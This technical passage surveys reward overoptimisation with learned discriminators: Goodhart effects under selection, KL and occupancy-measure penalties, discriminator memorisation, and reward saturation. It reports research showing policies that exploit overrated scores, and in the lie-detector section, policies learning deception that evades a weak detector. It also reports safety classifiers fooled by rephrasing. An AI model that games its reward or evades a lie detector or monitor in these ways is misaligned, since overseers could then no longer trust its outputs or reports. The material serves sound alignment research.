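$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[e]-\mathbb{E}_{q_0}[e] = \mathbb{E}_{q_0}\big[(w-1)\,e\big] = \mathrm{Cov}_{q_0}(w,e)$$

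Training makes the policy produce high-scoring outputs more often, including ones the discriminator overrates. Even if the discriminator's errors averaged zero at the start, its scores therefore usually become too high on average.

Suppose 99% of a policy's outputs resemble the discriminator's training examples. Half of them are worth 1, half are worth 0, and the discriminator scores them all correctly. The other 1% are unfamiliar and harmful, with a true value of −2. The discriminator overrates half of these by 4 points and underrates the other half by 4, so its errors cancel on average. Somebody now samples n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score:

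| n | Average score of the choice | Average true value | Chance that it is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 2% |
| 16 | 1.08 | 0.77 | 8% |
| 64 | 1.27 | 0.18 | 27% |
| 256 | 1.72 | −1.17 | 72% |

A little selection on the discriminator's score improves the outputs, but a lot makes them worse than no selection at all, even as the score keeps rising. The discriminator would be exactly right on 99% of fresh outputs from the original policy, but this doesn't prevent the failure because selection favors the other 1%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares this to selective inference, the statistical problem of judging a result that was chosen because it looked good.

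The decline in the table depends on the errors being largest where the outputs are bad. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) work out a milder case, in which the score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If quality and noise have equal variance, half of any gain in score is real and half is noise, so quality still rises with the score. Such noise alone cannot explain the fall in quality in their experiments, which they attribute mainly to outputs outside the scorer's training distribution.

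Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, measured the selection effect in simulated robots without training a policy against the reward model. At each step, a planner samples 256 action sequences close to the behaviour of a policy that imitates recorded data. It scores them with a reward model learned from pairwise judgements and acts on an average weighted towards the highest scores. Lowering the temperature makes the search harder by giving the highest scores more weight. On a drawer-opening task with 300 human-labelled pairs, the gentlest search opened the drawer in all 20 runs, but every setting below a certain temperature left it shut in all 20. Without any search, the imitating policy opened it in all ten runs. Across the tasks, harder search cut the true return by up to 76%, although the reward models still agreed with 75% to 97% of held-out labels.

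Most of the fault lay with the learned scorer rather than the search. On a running task, harder search lowered the return from 480 to 262 with the learned scorer but raised it from 884 to 980 with the true reward. On a hopping task, however, hard search lowered the return even with the true reward, because the planner looked only 20 steps ahead. With 2,000 synthetic labels instead of 500, hard search became safe on the drawer task, but it still reduced the return from 977 to 319 on a plate-sliding task.

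Bakshi and Bose also show that the covariance above cannot exceed the standard deviation of the errors multiplied by √χ², where the chi-squared divergence χ² is the average of (w − 1)² under the original distribution. Choosing the single best of 256 candidates gives √χ² of about 16, so even small errors can outweigh the expected gain. They used this bound to make a rule for when to stop searching harder, estimating the errors from 100 ranked pairs of the planner's own candidates. On the drawer and plate tasks, the rule kept 86% to 94% of the imitating policy's return and did slightly worse than not searching. It was the safest fix they tried, but it cannot detect a bias that the scorer shares with whoever ranks the pairs.

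### Keeping the policy near the data

If the damage grows with distance from the sampled outputs, developers can try to limit that distance. The usual tool is a KL penalty towards the starting policy. Gao and colleagues provided the classic measurements of how much distance a fixed scorer can bear. A large reward model played the part of human judges, supplying both the training labels and the gold reward, a measure of true quality that the policy never optimises. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and optimised against those, either with reinforcement learning or by picking the best of n samples. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that the gold reward followed

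$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where α and β depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data. Both curves rise and then fall, with peaks at d = α/2β and d = e^(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the first formula from data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. Larger reward models and more comparisons both allowed more optimisation before the decline.

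At any given distance from the starting policy, the KL penalty did not change the gold reward, so it worked like stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend on their training settings. A plausible explanation is that a KL penalty limits how far the policy moves but does not correct the scores that determine the direction.

Later work has extended the curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, although a quadratic in d fits about as well. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the best achievable gain depends on the amount of data, which Gao and colleagues had not managed to describe cleanly. With M comparisons and a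 KL budget of K nats, the gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. A smaller budget wastes information, and a larger one makes exploitation more likely. Experiments tested the dependence on M from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold judge. With the smallest reward model, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, against 80.3% for √M, but plain log M did almost as well at 99.0%. Under either form, adding comparisons brings poor returns. Going from 600 to 300,000 increases √log M by only 40%. These experiments selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model, so the law still needs to be tested on trained policies.

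A KL penalty can also fail altogether if the scorer's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are more common than they would be under an exponential distribution. Suppose a policy gives a small share ε of its probability to outputs that had a probability of e^(−k) under the starting policy. The penalty is about εk, and the gain is ε times the scorer's error on those outputs. If errors are normally distributed, errors that rare are only about √(2k) standard deviations in size, so for large k the penalty exceeds the gain. Heavy-tailed errors grow faster than k, so the gain eventually exceeds the penalty. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that in the heavy-tailed case some policies reach arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting policy. The reward models they examined looked light-tailed, but they expect that future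 reward sources could be different.

Developers may also add the penalty too late. *ARMOR* (2026) resumed training from the best model of a run that had begun to overoptimise, and penalised the policy for moving away from that model. The penalty was not enough to make training both stable and productive, and at a coefficient of 1.0 the policy stopped improving.

### Penalties on visited states

Small differences in a policy's actions can add up over many steps to very different outcomes. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (*Correlated Proxies*, 2024) give the example of a simulated insulin controller whose reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step than the original policy chooses similar actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. They therefore penalise differences in the occupancy measure, the record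 of which situations the policy reaches and what it does there.

Their main theorem assumes that the proxy reward, the one used in training, has a correlation of r with the true reward on the original policy's behaviour. Measuring each reward in standard deviations under that policy, they prove

$$\text{true gain} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

where χ² compares the new occupancy measure with the original one. With r = 0.9 and χ² = 1, the proxy gain must exceed 0.44 standard deviations before the theorem guarantees any true improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can provide such a guarantee in general.

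The choice of χ² over KL divergence also matters. In the earlier example, where a task reward raised the probability of a harmful output from one in a million to 2%, the KL divergence was only 0.19 nats, but the χ² divergence was about 464. This is because χ² squares the ratio of the new probability to the old one, while KL takes the logarithm of that ratio.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five environments, and measured the true reward (higher is better):

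| Environment | Original policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Optimising without a penalty was worse than leaving the policy unchanged in every environment. In glucose control, most of the improvement came from penalising the states the policy visited as well as its actions, since χ² on actions alone scored −74.8 and KL on states and actions scored −48.9. For a language model that writes a single reply, penalising actions alone is the same as penalising states and actions, and the advantage of χ² over KL was small. These figures use the best weight for each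 penalty, and finding that weight takes some knowledge of the true reward.

Nobody can compute the occupancy divergence directly, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate it with another discriminator, which they keep training as the policy changes. The remedy for one discriminator's errors therefore relies on a second discriminator with the same estimation problem. The second discriminator's task is easier while the penalty works, because the two distributions overlap. If the policy does move far away, the distance estimate is likely to become unreliable when its accuracy matters most.

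### Detector accuracy and KL strength in a test of honesty

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) provides the most direct safety evidence. Its discriminator was a lie detector trained on a language model's internal activations, with each response labelled as truthful or deceptive. These are safety labels, so the experiment tests the effect of a fixed classifier's errors without the complications of source labels. Cundy and Gleave trained the detector on 5% of a 65,000-example dataset and used it to help simulated labellers judge the rest. A truthful response earned 1 point, a lie that the detector caught earned −1, and a lie that it missed earned 2, to represent people who prefer a pleasing falsehood when they don't notice that it is false. They then trained a reward model on the resulting preferences and trained the policy against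 that model.

The outcome depended heavily on the detector's true positive rate, the share of lies it catches. After reinforcement learning, 8% of the policy's responses were deceptive when the detector caught 95% of lies, compared with 93% when it caught 57%. Deception rose abruptly as the true positive rate fell, and exceeded 85% of responses once that rate was below about 75%. If the policy had lied without regard to the detector, its average reward for lying would have been 2 − 3t at a true positive rate of t, which exceeds the 1 point for honesty only when t is below a third. The actual threshold was much higher, which suggests that training selected lies that the detector scored too high, so the detector's accuracy on the original dataset overstated its accuracy on the policy's own outputs.

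A stronger KL penalty made the policy more honest when the detector was mediocre. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, roughly 90% of responses were undetected lies at coefficients below 0.05, and the deception rate fell towards zero as the coefficient increased. With a detector that caught about 91%, the coefficient made much less difference. The stronger detector setting raised the specified false alarm rate from 0.1% to 1%, which seems a small drawback. Direct preference optimisation, which learns from a fixed set of response pairs instead of sampling from the policy, kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates. This method gives the policy much less opportunity to learn which responses the scorer overrates.

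Cundy and Gleave recommend true positive rates above 90%, strong regularisation towards an already honest model, and a separate monitor that is not used in training. The exact thresholds probably won't apply in other settings, since they come from one dataset and from models of at most 8 billion parameters that had already been trained to be honest. Cundy and Gleave also doubt that KL penalties this strong are practical for frontier reasoning models, whose developers have been using smaller and smaller coefficients.

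## Why does a discriminator memorise its training examples?

A frozen discriminator becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the discriminator's training data, but a discriminator can also fail before the policy moves. A discriminator with enough parameters can overfit, meaning that it learns its training examples one by one and then misjudges new examples from the same sources. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Thanh-Tung, Tran and Venkatesh, 2019) estimates overfitting as the gap between a discriminator's performance on its training examples and its performance on examples from the same sources that were not used in training.

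With source labels, reference examples are usually scarcer than policy outputs. The policy can produce new outputs without limit, while the developer may have only a few hundred reference examples and reuse them at every refit. An overfitted discriminator memorises these examples and gives low scores to everything else, including good answers that whoever wrote the examples could have written.

### Fitting any labels with 4,096 features

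Suppose a developer has 200 labelled answers and describes each with 4,096 numbers, which is how many Llama 3.1 8B uses to represent a token at each layer. The discriminator is linear, so it multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Put the answers in a table X with 200 rows and 4,096 columns, and write the labels as a list t of +1s and −1s. If the examples are in general position, meaning here that no row is a weighted sum of the others, then the weights

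$$w = X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1}\,t$$

give Xw = t, so every training example gets exactly its own label as its score. The formula works for any t. There are about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ ways to label 200 examples, and this classifier can fit all of them, including labels assigned by coin flips. Perfect training accuracy is therefore no evidence that the discriminator has learned anything about safety. Even with 8,192 examples, a linear classifier could fit half of all possible labellings.

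The fit also leaves most of the weights undetermined. The developer could change w in 3,896 independent directions without affecting any training score, and such changes can give a new answer almost any score. The discriminator's scores for new answers therefore depend on which of these solutions training reaches.

Held-out examples can reveal memorisation, but the test is weak when data are scarce. If the developer sets aside 40 of the 200 answers and the discriminator classifies all 40 correctly, its true error rate could still be as high as about 7% at the 95% confidence level. A policy that produces thousands of outputs between refits would have many chances to find those errors.

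### What happens as image sets shrink

In *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020) observed overfitting directly by training the same image GAN on subsets of 70,000 face images. They measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when the statistics of generated and real images are more alike. In every run, FID fell at first and then began to rise, and the rise started earlier in runs with fewer images.

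At first, the discriminator's logits for real and generated images overlapped. They drifted apart as the discriminator became more confident, and FID began to worsen at about the point where they stopped overlapping. Over the same period, the discriminator became less accurate on held-out real images, scoring them more and more like generated images. Better discrimination is therefore unlikely to explain the drift.

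Overfitting also changed what the generator could learn. Karras and colleagues found that the gradients it received had become very simple, because the discriminator was responding to only a handful of features. The generator could produce those features in images that otherwise made no sense. This is exploitation in the sense used here, and it happened even though the discriminator was updated throughout.

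Karras and colleagues found that using a smaller discriminator generally made the images worse without preventing overfitting. Five years later, De Mitri, Wang and Huber (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, still described GAN performance as deteriorating rapidly when data are limited.

### How adaptive augmentation responds

Karras and colleagues address memorisation by randomly altering the images before the discriminator receives them, for example by shifting, rotating or recolouring them. The discriminator then rarely sees the same picture twice, which makes individual pictures harder to memorise. They apply each alteration with the same probability, p.

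The best p depends on the amount of data. Strong augmentation helped with 2,000 images, but with 140,000 (the full collection plus mirror images) every kind was harmful. Karras and colleagues therefore adjust p during training according to how badly the discriminator is overfitting. They tested two measures of this, where s is the logit and the bars denote averages over recent batches:

$$r_v = \frac{\bar s_{\text{train}} - \bar s_{\text{held-out}}}{\bar s_{\text{train}} - \bar s_{\text{generated}}} \qquad\qquad r_t = \overline{\mathrm{sign}(s_{\text{train}})}$$

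Both measures are 0 when there is no overfitting and 1 when overfitting is complete. If the average logit is 2 for training images, −1 for held-out images and −2 for generated ones, r_v is 0.75, because the held-out average is three quarters of the way from the training average to the generated one. Karras and colleagues preferred the other measure, r_t, because it needs no held-out images. Their target for r_t was 0.6, which means that 80% of the training images have positive logits. The algorithm starts with p at zero and checks r_t every four batches, raising p by a small step if r_t is above the target and lowering it if r_t is below.

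The method worked well on very small collections. On 1,336 museum portraits, it reduced the kernel inception distance, which is similar to FID but more reliable for small sets, from 35.66 to 2.41 thousandths. But augmentation helps only up to a point. With 2,000 faces, p climbed until the discriminator almost never received an unaltered image, and FID started to worsen once p passed about 0.5.

Safety training would probably need r_v. If a policy often produces harmful answers and the reference data are safe, even a perfect discriminator gives nearly every reference answer a positive logit. r_t would then be close to 1 and wrongly indicate overfitting, while r_v would stay near zero because held-out reference answers would score as high as the training ones. However, computing r_v requires keeping some of the scarce reference answers out of training.

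The alterations also have to be chosen so that the policy doesn't learn to imitate them. Karras and colleagues apply them to both real and generated images. If every image were rotated by a random multiple of 90 degrees, the discriminator could not tell which way up the originals were, and the generator could produce sideways faces without penalty. If some images skip the rotation, upright faces are more common among the altered real images, and the generator has to match that. In practice, they found that the generator was unlikely to copy the alterations as long as the probability of applying each one stayed below 0.8. A developer who deleted random sentences from answers to prevent memorisation would need to leave enough answers whole for the same reason. Otherwise, the policy could omit a safety warning without penalty.

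### The pull towards individual examples

Thanh-Tung and colleagues explain that a sufficiently flexible discriminator can score every real training example 1 and every generated one 0, however good the generator has become. This is possible because finite samples from two continuous distributions share no points, with probability 1, even if the distributions are identical. The overfitted discriminator's scores on its training data then contain no information about the distance between the real and generated distributions. Language is discrete, so exact repeats are possible, but they are very unlikely in answers hundreds of words long.

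The optimal-discriminator formula p/(p + q) leads to the same result if p is the list of reference examples rather than the distribution they came from. Suppose the list has 200 answers of 500 tokens each, and the policy's probability for each is e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or about 37% per token. Each answer makes up 1/200 of the list, so its logit is 500 − log 200, or about 495. Any answer not on the list has a logit of minus infinity. A policy can do well under this discriminator only by reproducing the 200 answers word for word. Real discriminators are smoother and also reward near copies, but they still train the policy towards the particular examples on the list.

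In image GANs this pull can become very strong. Suppose the discriminator always scores a real image and a generated one at least 0.5 apart. If the images are a distance of 1 apart, the average slope of the score between them is at least 0.5. If the distance shrinks to 0.01, the average slope is at least 50. In a batch of 64 generated images where one is that close to a real image and the other 63 have slopes of 0.5, the one image contributes more to the update than the others combined (50 against at most 31.5). The generator then moves many of its images towards the same training example, and Thanh-Tung and colleagues give this as a cause of mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a few kinds of output. Their remedy is a gradient penalty. They also show that Goodfellow and colleagues' schedule of one discriminator update per generator update helps to prevent overfitting, because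 the discriminator doesn't have time to memorise the training examples.

A language model policy doesn't receive these slopes, because reinforcement learning uses only the scores. It has to sample something close to a memorised answer before the discriminator rewards it. A discriminator that has memorised its examples will therefore probably reward stock phrases copied from the reference data, or give uniformly low scores that leave the policy little to learn from.

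### What a small discriminator cannot detect

Limiting the discriminator's capacity creates the opposite danger. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, prove that a discriminator generalises if the training data are large enough relative to its number of parameters. For a discriminator with k parameters, about k/ε² samples from each source are enough to bring the difference it measures between the samples within ε of the difference it would measure between the full distributions. This estimate omits constants and logarithmic factors, so it gives only orders of magnitude.

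For a linear discriminator with 4,096 weights and 200 examples, ε is about 4.5. The measured difference cannot exceed 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Reducing ε to 0.1 would take roughly 400,000 examples. With 10 weights and 200 examples, ε is about 0.22, which is low enough to be informative.

But the same theorem shows how a policy can pass the test without reproducing the reference behaviour. Suppose the policy only outputs random choices from a fixed set of about k/ε² examples drawn from the reference distribution. That set is a large enough sample that the discriminator cannot measure a difference of more than ε between the policy's outputs and the full distribution. Arora and colleagues point out that giving the discriminator more training examples doesn't help, because it is limited by its capacity.

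A linear discriminator's best response is to output 1/2 for every input if each feature has the same average in both sources, which is the condition that Wiliński and colleagues proved for PARED. With 4,096 features, Carathéodory's theorem guarantees that some mixture of at most 4,097 reference outputs has the same averages as the whole reference distribution. A policy that gives only those answers, in the right proportions, is therefore indistinguishable to the discriminator from people who could write billions of different ones. The policy might never produce the careful reply that the reference data contain for a rare emergency, and the discriminator would not detect the omission.

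*On the Discrimination-Generalization Trade-off in GANs* (Zhang et al., 2017) states the resulting conflict formally. The set of functions that the discriminator can represent must be large enough to identify the target distribution uniquely, but small enough that the discriminator doesn't just memorise samples. The first requirement is easy to meet. The paper proves that two distributions are identical if no single-neuron network can find any difference between them. But training never reduces the difference to exactly zero, and a small discriminator may find only a tiny difference between distributions that are far apart. Larger networks detect such differences more easily, but they need more data to do so reliably.

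A safety discriminator small enough to generalise from 200 examples can check only a few properties of an answer, while one large enough to check the rest can memorise the examples. Parameter count is also a crude guide, since Karras and colleagues got worse results from smaller discriminators. The features the discriminator uses matter more.

### Features that are irrelevant to the task

Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) show in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* that a discriminator can rely on the wrong features even in a simple, controlled setting. A simulated robot arm had to learn from 100 human demonstrations to lift a red block, with a discriminator judging camera images. Adversarial imitation succeeded at first, but failed when the researchers added two blocks irrelevant to the task. The discriminator had memorised where the blocks started in all 100 demonstrations, and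 could recognise a demonstration from that alone.

Two experiments confirmed the diagnosis. In the first, the discriminator scored 25 further demonstrations below 0.5, as if the robot had produced them, while its scores for the training demonstrations approached 1. In the second, the robot's attempts started from the same block positions as the demonstrations, so the discriminator could no longer use those positions to tell the two apart, and the robot learned much better.

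General-purpose regularisation cannot fully solve this problem. The discriminator must locate blocks to tell whether the robot has lifted the red one, but it should ignore the positions of the other two, and the source labels don't indicate which blocks matter. The problem gets worse as the policy improves, because the robot's initial clumsiness stops being a good clue to the source and only the irrelevant features are left.

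Żołna and colleagues supply the missing information by collecting images in which only irrelevant features can reveal the source, such as the first ten frames of each episode, before work on the task has begun. Whenever the discriminator classifies at least half of these images correctly, training reverses its objective on them, so that it unlearns the features it was using. With this constraint and random alterations to the images, the robot scored about 180 out of 200 on the task with extra blocks. It scored about 30 with the alterations alone and only about 10 with the constraint alone, so both were necessary.

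A language-model version could have both the reference writers and the policy answer trivial questions, such as what the capital of France is. Neither set of answers contains anything unsafe, so a discriminator that can tell them apart must be using style. This would work only for the kinds of irrelevant differences that the developers thought to include.

Other experiments have produced similar shortcuts. In *SeMAIL* (2023), the demonstration videos had different backgrounds from the learner's own. When the discriminator received all the visual information, it scored the learner close to zero and taught it almost nothing. When restricted to the moving body, it scored the learner near 0.5 and guided it towards the demonstrated behaviour. In dialogue, *Limitation Learning* (2025) found that a discriminator gave its highest rewards to replies consisting of a word and a question mark, and also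 rewarded a few nonsensical sequences highly.

More data doesn't necessarily remove such shortcuts. Damani and colleagues trained a story-writing model with 25,000 human stories as reference data. When the discriminator was given the full stories, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the model's stories fluctuated widely during training. When it was given short descriptions of plot, style and tone instead, training was steadier and the model received more reward.

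### Pretrained features as a remedy

Developers can also take the features from a network that has already learned from a large general dataset, and use the scarce examples only to train a small classifier on top. Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Ensembling Off-the-shelf Models for GAN Training*, did this for images. They froze networks built for tasks such as image recognition, added a small trainable classifier to each, and used these alongside the ordinary discriminator. The new discriminators were more accurate on held-out images, and FID improved substantially:

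| Training images | Ordinary GAN | Adaptive augmentation | Plus one pretrained network | Plus three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 faces | 62.16 | 19.57 | 11.43 | 10.58 |
| 10,000 faces | 16.07 | 8.38 | 6.90 | 5.90 |
| 1,000 cats | 185.75 | 41.14 | 15.49 | 12.19 |
| 10,000 cats | 18.59 | 13.25 | 8.37 | 6.86 |

With 10,000 cat pictures, the method matched an ordinary GAN trained on 1.6 million. But Kumari and colleagues warn that simply using a strong pretrained network as the discriminator leads to overfitting, especially with little data. Training also diverged when they removed the ordinary discriminator and kept only the pretrained ones.

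The evidence from safety classifiers is much less encouraging. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers to recognise malicious requests from the frozen internal features of language models, using at most 500 examples from each dataset. One classifier, which used features from Llama 3.1 8B, got 99.5% of held-out requests right but caught only 29.0% of the malicious requests in HarmBench and 41.7% of those in AdvBench, two other datasets. Classifiers built on larger models did no better, and one built on a 27-billion-parameter model caught none of the HarmBench requests.

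These classifiers had passed the standard test for overfitting by doing well on unseen requests from the same dataset, so they had not memorised individual requests. But they had learned the dataset's peculiarities. Held-out examples share those peculiarities, so developers need to test a safety discriminator on data that somebody else collected in a different way.

Wang and colleagues identified some of the peculiarities by rewriting malicious requests as harmless ones with the same structure, such as by changing "bomb" to "bread" in a request for instructions. A Llama-based classifier that had been 99.5% accurate on the original AdvBench requests classified only 20.6% of the harmless versions correctly and flagged the rest as malicious. When they paraphrased the harmless versions to remove the typical phrasing, accuracy recovered to 96.0%. The classifiers also reacted to individual words,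 and flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process.

These experiments used requests, and the results may differ for a policy's answers. But a policy can easily change its phrasing and vocabulary, so a discriminator that relies on them would be easy to exploit. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the language models directly whether requests were safe, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on every dataset tested. The pretrained models already had the knowledge needed to recognise harm, but a few hundred labelled examples were not enough to train the classifiers to use it.

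## When does the discriminator's signal vanish or turn to noise?

A discriminator can classify every output correctly but give all of the policy's outputs nearly the same low score, so the policy cannot learn which of them are better. This is called saturation. Arjovsky and Bottou analysed it in image GANs, where the generator learns from the discriminator's gradient. A policy learns from scores instead, so only part of their analysis applies.

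### Why a perfect discriminator has no gradient

Arjovsky and Bottou point out that, in practice, a GAN generator's updates get worse as the discriminator improves. In theory, a better discriminator should help the generator, because the GAN objective then measures the Jensen-Shannon divergence more accurately. Arjovsky and Bottou's explanation depends on the support of each distribution, which is roughly the set of outputs it can produce.

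Suppose a gap of width δ separates the supports of the real and generated images. A discriminator can then output 1 everywhere within δ/3 of the real images, output 0 everywhere within δ/3 of the generated ones, and change smoothly in between. It makes no errors, so it is optimal. But its score is constant around every generated image, so its gradient there is zero and gives the generator no direction in which to improve.

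A perfect discriminator also exists when the supports cross, provided that both are thin. A generator that turns 100 random numbers into the 12,288 values of a small colour picture can reach only a thin surface in the space of possible pictures, and there is good evidence that real images lie on a thin surface too. Two such surfaces normally meet in an even thinner set, just as two curves on a sheet of paper normally cross at isolated points. The chance of sampling an image from the crossing is zero, so the discriminator can still be perfect, with zero gradient almost everywhere. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is then at its maximum, log 2, however close together the surfaces are, so it is the same for a generator whose pictures are almost indistinguishable from photographs as for one that produces static.

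Real discriminators only approach perfection, so Arjovsky and Bottou also bound the gradient along the way. Let ε be the largest combined error in the discriminator's score and slope, compared with the perfect discriminator, and let M limit how strongly the generator's parameters affect its images. The gradient of log(1 − D) is the slope of D, which is at most ε on generated images, divided by 1 − D, which is at least 1 − ε. Multiplying by the generator's sensitivity gives

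$$\big\|\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1-D(g_\theta(z)))]\big\| < M\,\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

where g_θ(z) is the image that the generator makes from random input z. At ε = 0.1 the gradient is below 0.11M, and at ε = 0.001 it is below about 0.001M.

### Unstable updates from −log D

GAN developers often avoid this problem by training the generator to minimise −log D, which is the same as using log D as a reward. The gradient is then the slope of D divided by D. For a nearly perfect discriminator, both are close to zero on generated images, so their ratio depends on tiny errors. Arjovsky and Bottou model the errors in the score and the slope as independent Gaussian noise, and prove that each component of the update then follows a Cauchy distribution. Its tails are so heavy that it has no mean or variance, and averaging over a larger batch does not make the update steadier.

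The model is an idealisation. Arjovsky and Bottou concede that the independence assumption is too strong, and Gaussian errors around zero would also make D negative half the time. The formula that most discriminators use gives a more realistic picture. If D is the logit s squashed into a probability, then

$$\nabla[-\log(1-D)] = D\,\nabla s \qquad\qquad \nabla \log D = (1-D)\,\nabla s$$

As D approaches 0, the first gradient vanishes and the second approaches the slope of the logit. When the training samples are separable, that slope depends on how long the discriminator has trained, as in the earlier example of two Gaussians. Longer training can therefore make the updates larger without making them more informative.

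To test the theory, Arjovsky and Bottou trained a standard image GAN for 1, 10 and 25 passes through the data. At each point they froze the generator and trained a discriminator from scratch. Even against the generator trained for 25 passes, whose images were very good, the discriminator's error fell rapidly towards zero. Its accuracy sometimes reached 100% in fewer than 50 iterations. With the original objective, the generator's gradient shrank by up to five orders of magnitude after 4,000 discriminator iterations. With −log D, the gradient grew quickly and became noisier, except when the GAN had already converged. Updates that used this gradient made the images markedly worse.

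### What carries over to a policy

A discriminator that scores every harmful answer 0.2 and every safe one 0.4 has no useful slope around either kind of answer, but it still trains a policy well because the policy uses only the scores. The policy loses its signal only when different outputs get the same score.

Hausman, Chebotar and colleagues (2017) encountered a vanishing training signal in *Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets*, where they trained simulated robots to imitate several skills at once. They treat high discriminator accuracy as the first indicator of unstable training, because the reward then becomes flat and the policy's gradient vanishes.

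For language models, Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a counterpart to the GAN bound. With rewards between −1 and 1, the gradient of the average reward V for a prompt x satisfies

$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x)\| \le 6\,L\,\gamma\,\sigma^{2/3}$$

where L is the length of the output, γ limits how strongly the parameters affect the model's raw token scores, and σ is the standard deviation of the reward across the model's answers to x. If σ falls by a factor of 1,000, the bound falls by a factor of 100. The average reward does not appear on the right-hand side, so the gradient can vanish even if all the answers are bad. Razin and colleagues show that the same happens with PPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each policy change. Optimisers that rescale gradients don't help either, because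 they rescale the whole batch and not each prompt. In tests with two small language models, three of seven datasets contained many prompts whose answers all earned similarly poor rewards, and reinforcement learning had little effect on those prompts.

The perfect-discriminator theorem does not apply exactly to a language model, because the model gives every sequence of tokens some probability. It could therefore produce any of the reference answers, so no classifier can be certain of the source. But the overlap may be too small to matter. If the sources differ by 25 nats, as in the earlier example of 500-token answers, a typical policy answer is about 70 billion times as likely under the policy as under the reference distribution. A batch of a few thousand answers will almost certainly be separable, and a flexible discriminator can then push all of the policy's scores towards zero.

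### Three rewards under saturation

The effect of saturation on the policy depends on how developers convert D into a reward. The table shows how much each reward grows when an output's logit rises by 1:

| Logit rises | D rises | Gain in −log(1−D) | Gain in log D | Gain in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 to −9 | 0.00005 to 0.00012 | 0.00008 | 1.00 | 1 |
| −5 to −4 | 0.007 to 0.018 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1 |
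| −1 to 0 | 0.27 to 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 1 |
| 9 to 10 | 0.99988 to 0.99995 | 1.00 | 0.00008 | 1 |

When the discriminator confidently recognises the policy's outputs, D is near 0 and −log(1−D) is almost flat, while log D and the logit still vary from one output to another. When D is near 1, log D is almost flat instead. This helps against exploitation, because log D can never exceed 0, however much the discriminator overrates an output. The other two rewards have no upper limit, and both reach about 11.5 when the discriminator mistakenly gives an output a score of 0.99999.

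Preserving differences between very low scores helps only if those differences are accurate. In *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023) analysed the noise in rewards from a discriminator that learns alongside the policy. They show that taking the logarithm of the discriminator's probability multiplies the variance of small errors by roughly 1/p², where p is the correct value. If p is 0.5, an error of 0.01 changes the logarithm by only 0.02. If p is 0.02, overestimating it by 0.01 raises the logarithm by 0.41, and underestimating it by as much lowers the logarithm by 0.69.

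Li and colleagues therefore use the probability itself as the reward, minus a baseline, and replace negative values with zero. On three tasks (recognising digits from small glimpses, discovering distinct movement skills and counting partly hidden objects), this reward led to faster learning and better results than the logarithm. With a fully trained discriminator, the two rewards did about equally well, so noise from the immature discriminator probably caused the difference. But in these tasks, the discriminator and the policy are trained towards the same goal. A skill discriminator, for example, is trained to identify which skill the policy is performing, and the policy earns reward for making this easy. A source-labelled discriminator is trained against the policy and can score all the policy's outputs near zero, where the probability is as flat as −log(1−D).

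Experiments in adversarial imitation favour −log(1−D), but probably because it is always positive, not because of saturation. *Wasserstein Distance guided Adversarial Imitation Learning with Reward Shape Exploration* (2020) found that this and two other always-positive rewards worked on all three of its control tasks. The logit and log D worked only on HalfCheetah, a running task, and did no better than random actions on the other two. Wang (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, reached a similar conclusion about −log(1−D) and the logit with four imitation algorithms and a wider range of tasks. In many such tasks the episode ends when the robot falls, so a policy that gets a negative reward at every step does best by falling early. HalfCheetah episodes have a fixed length, so the policy can't end them early. For a language model that gets one reward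 per answer, the sign makes no difference once developers subtract the average reward.

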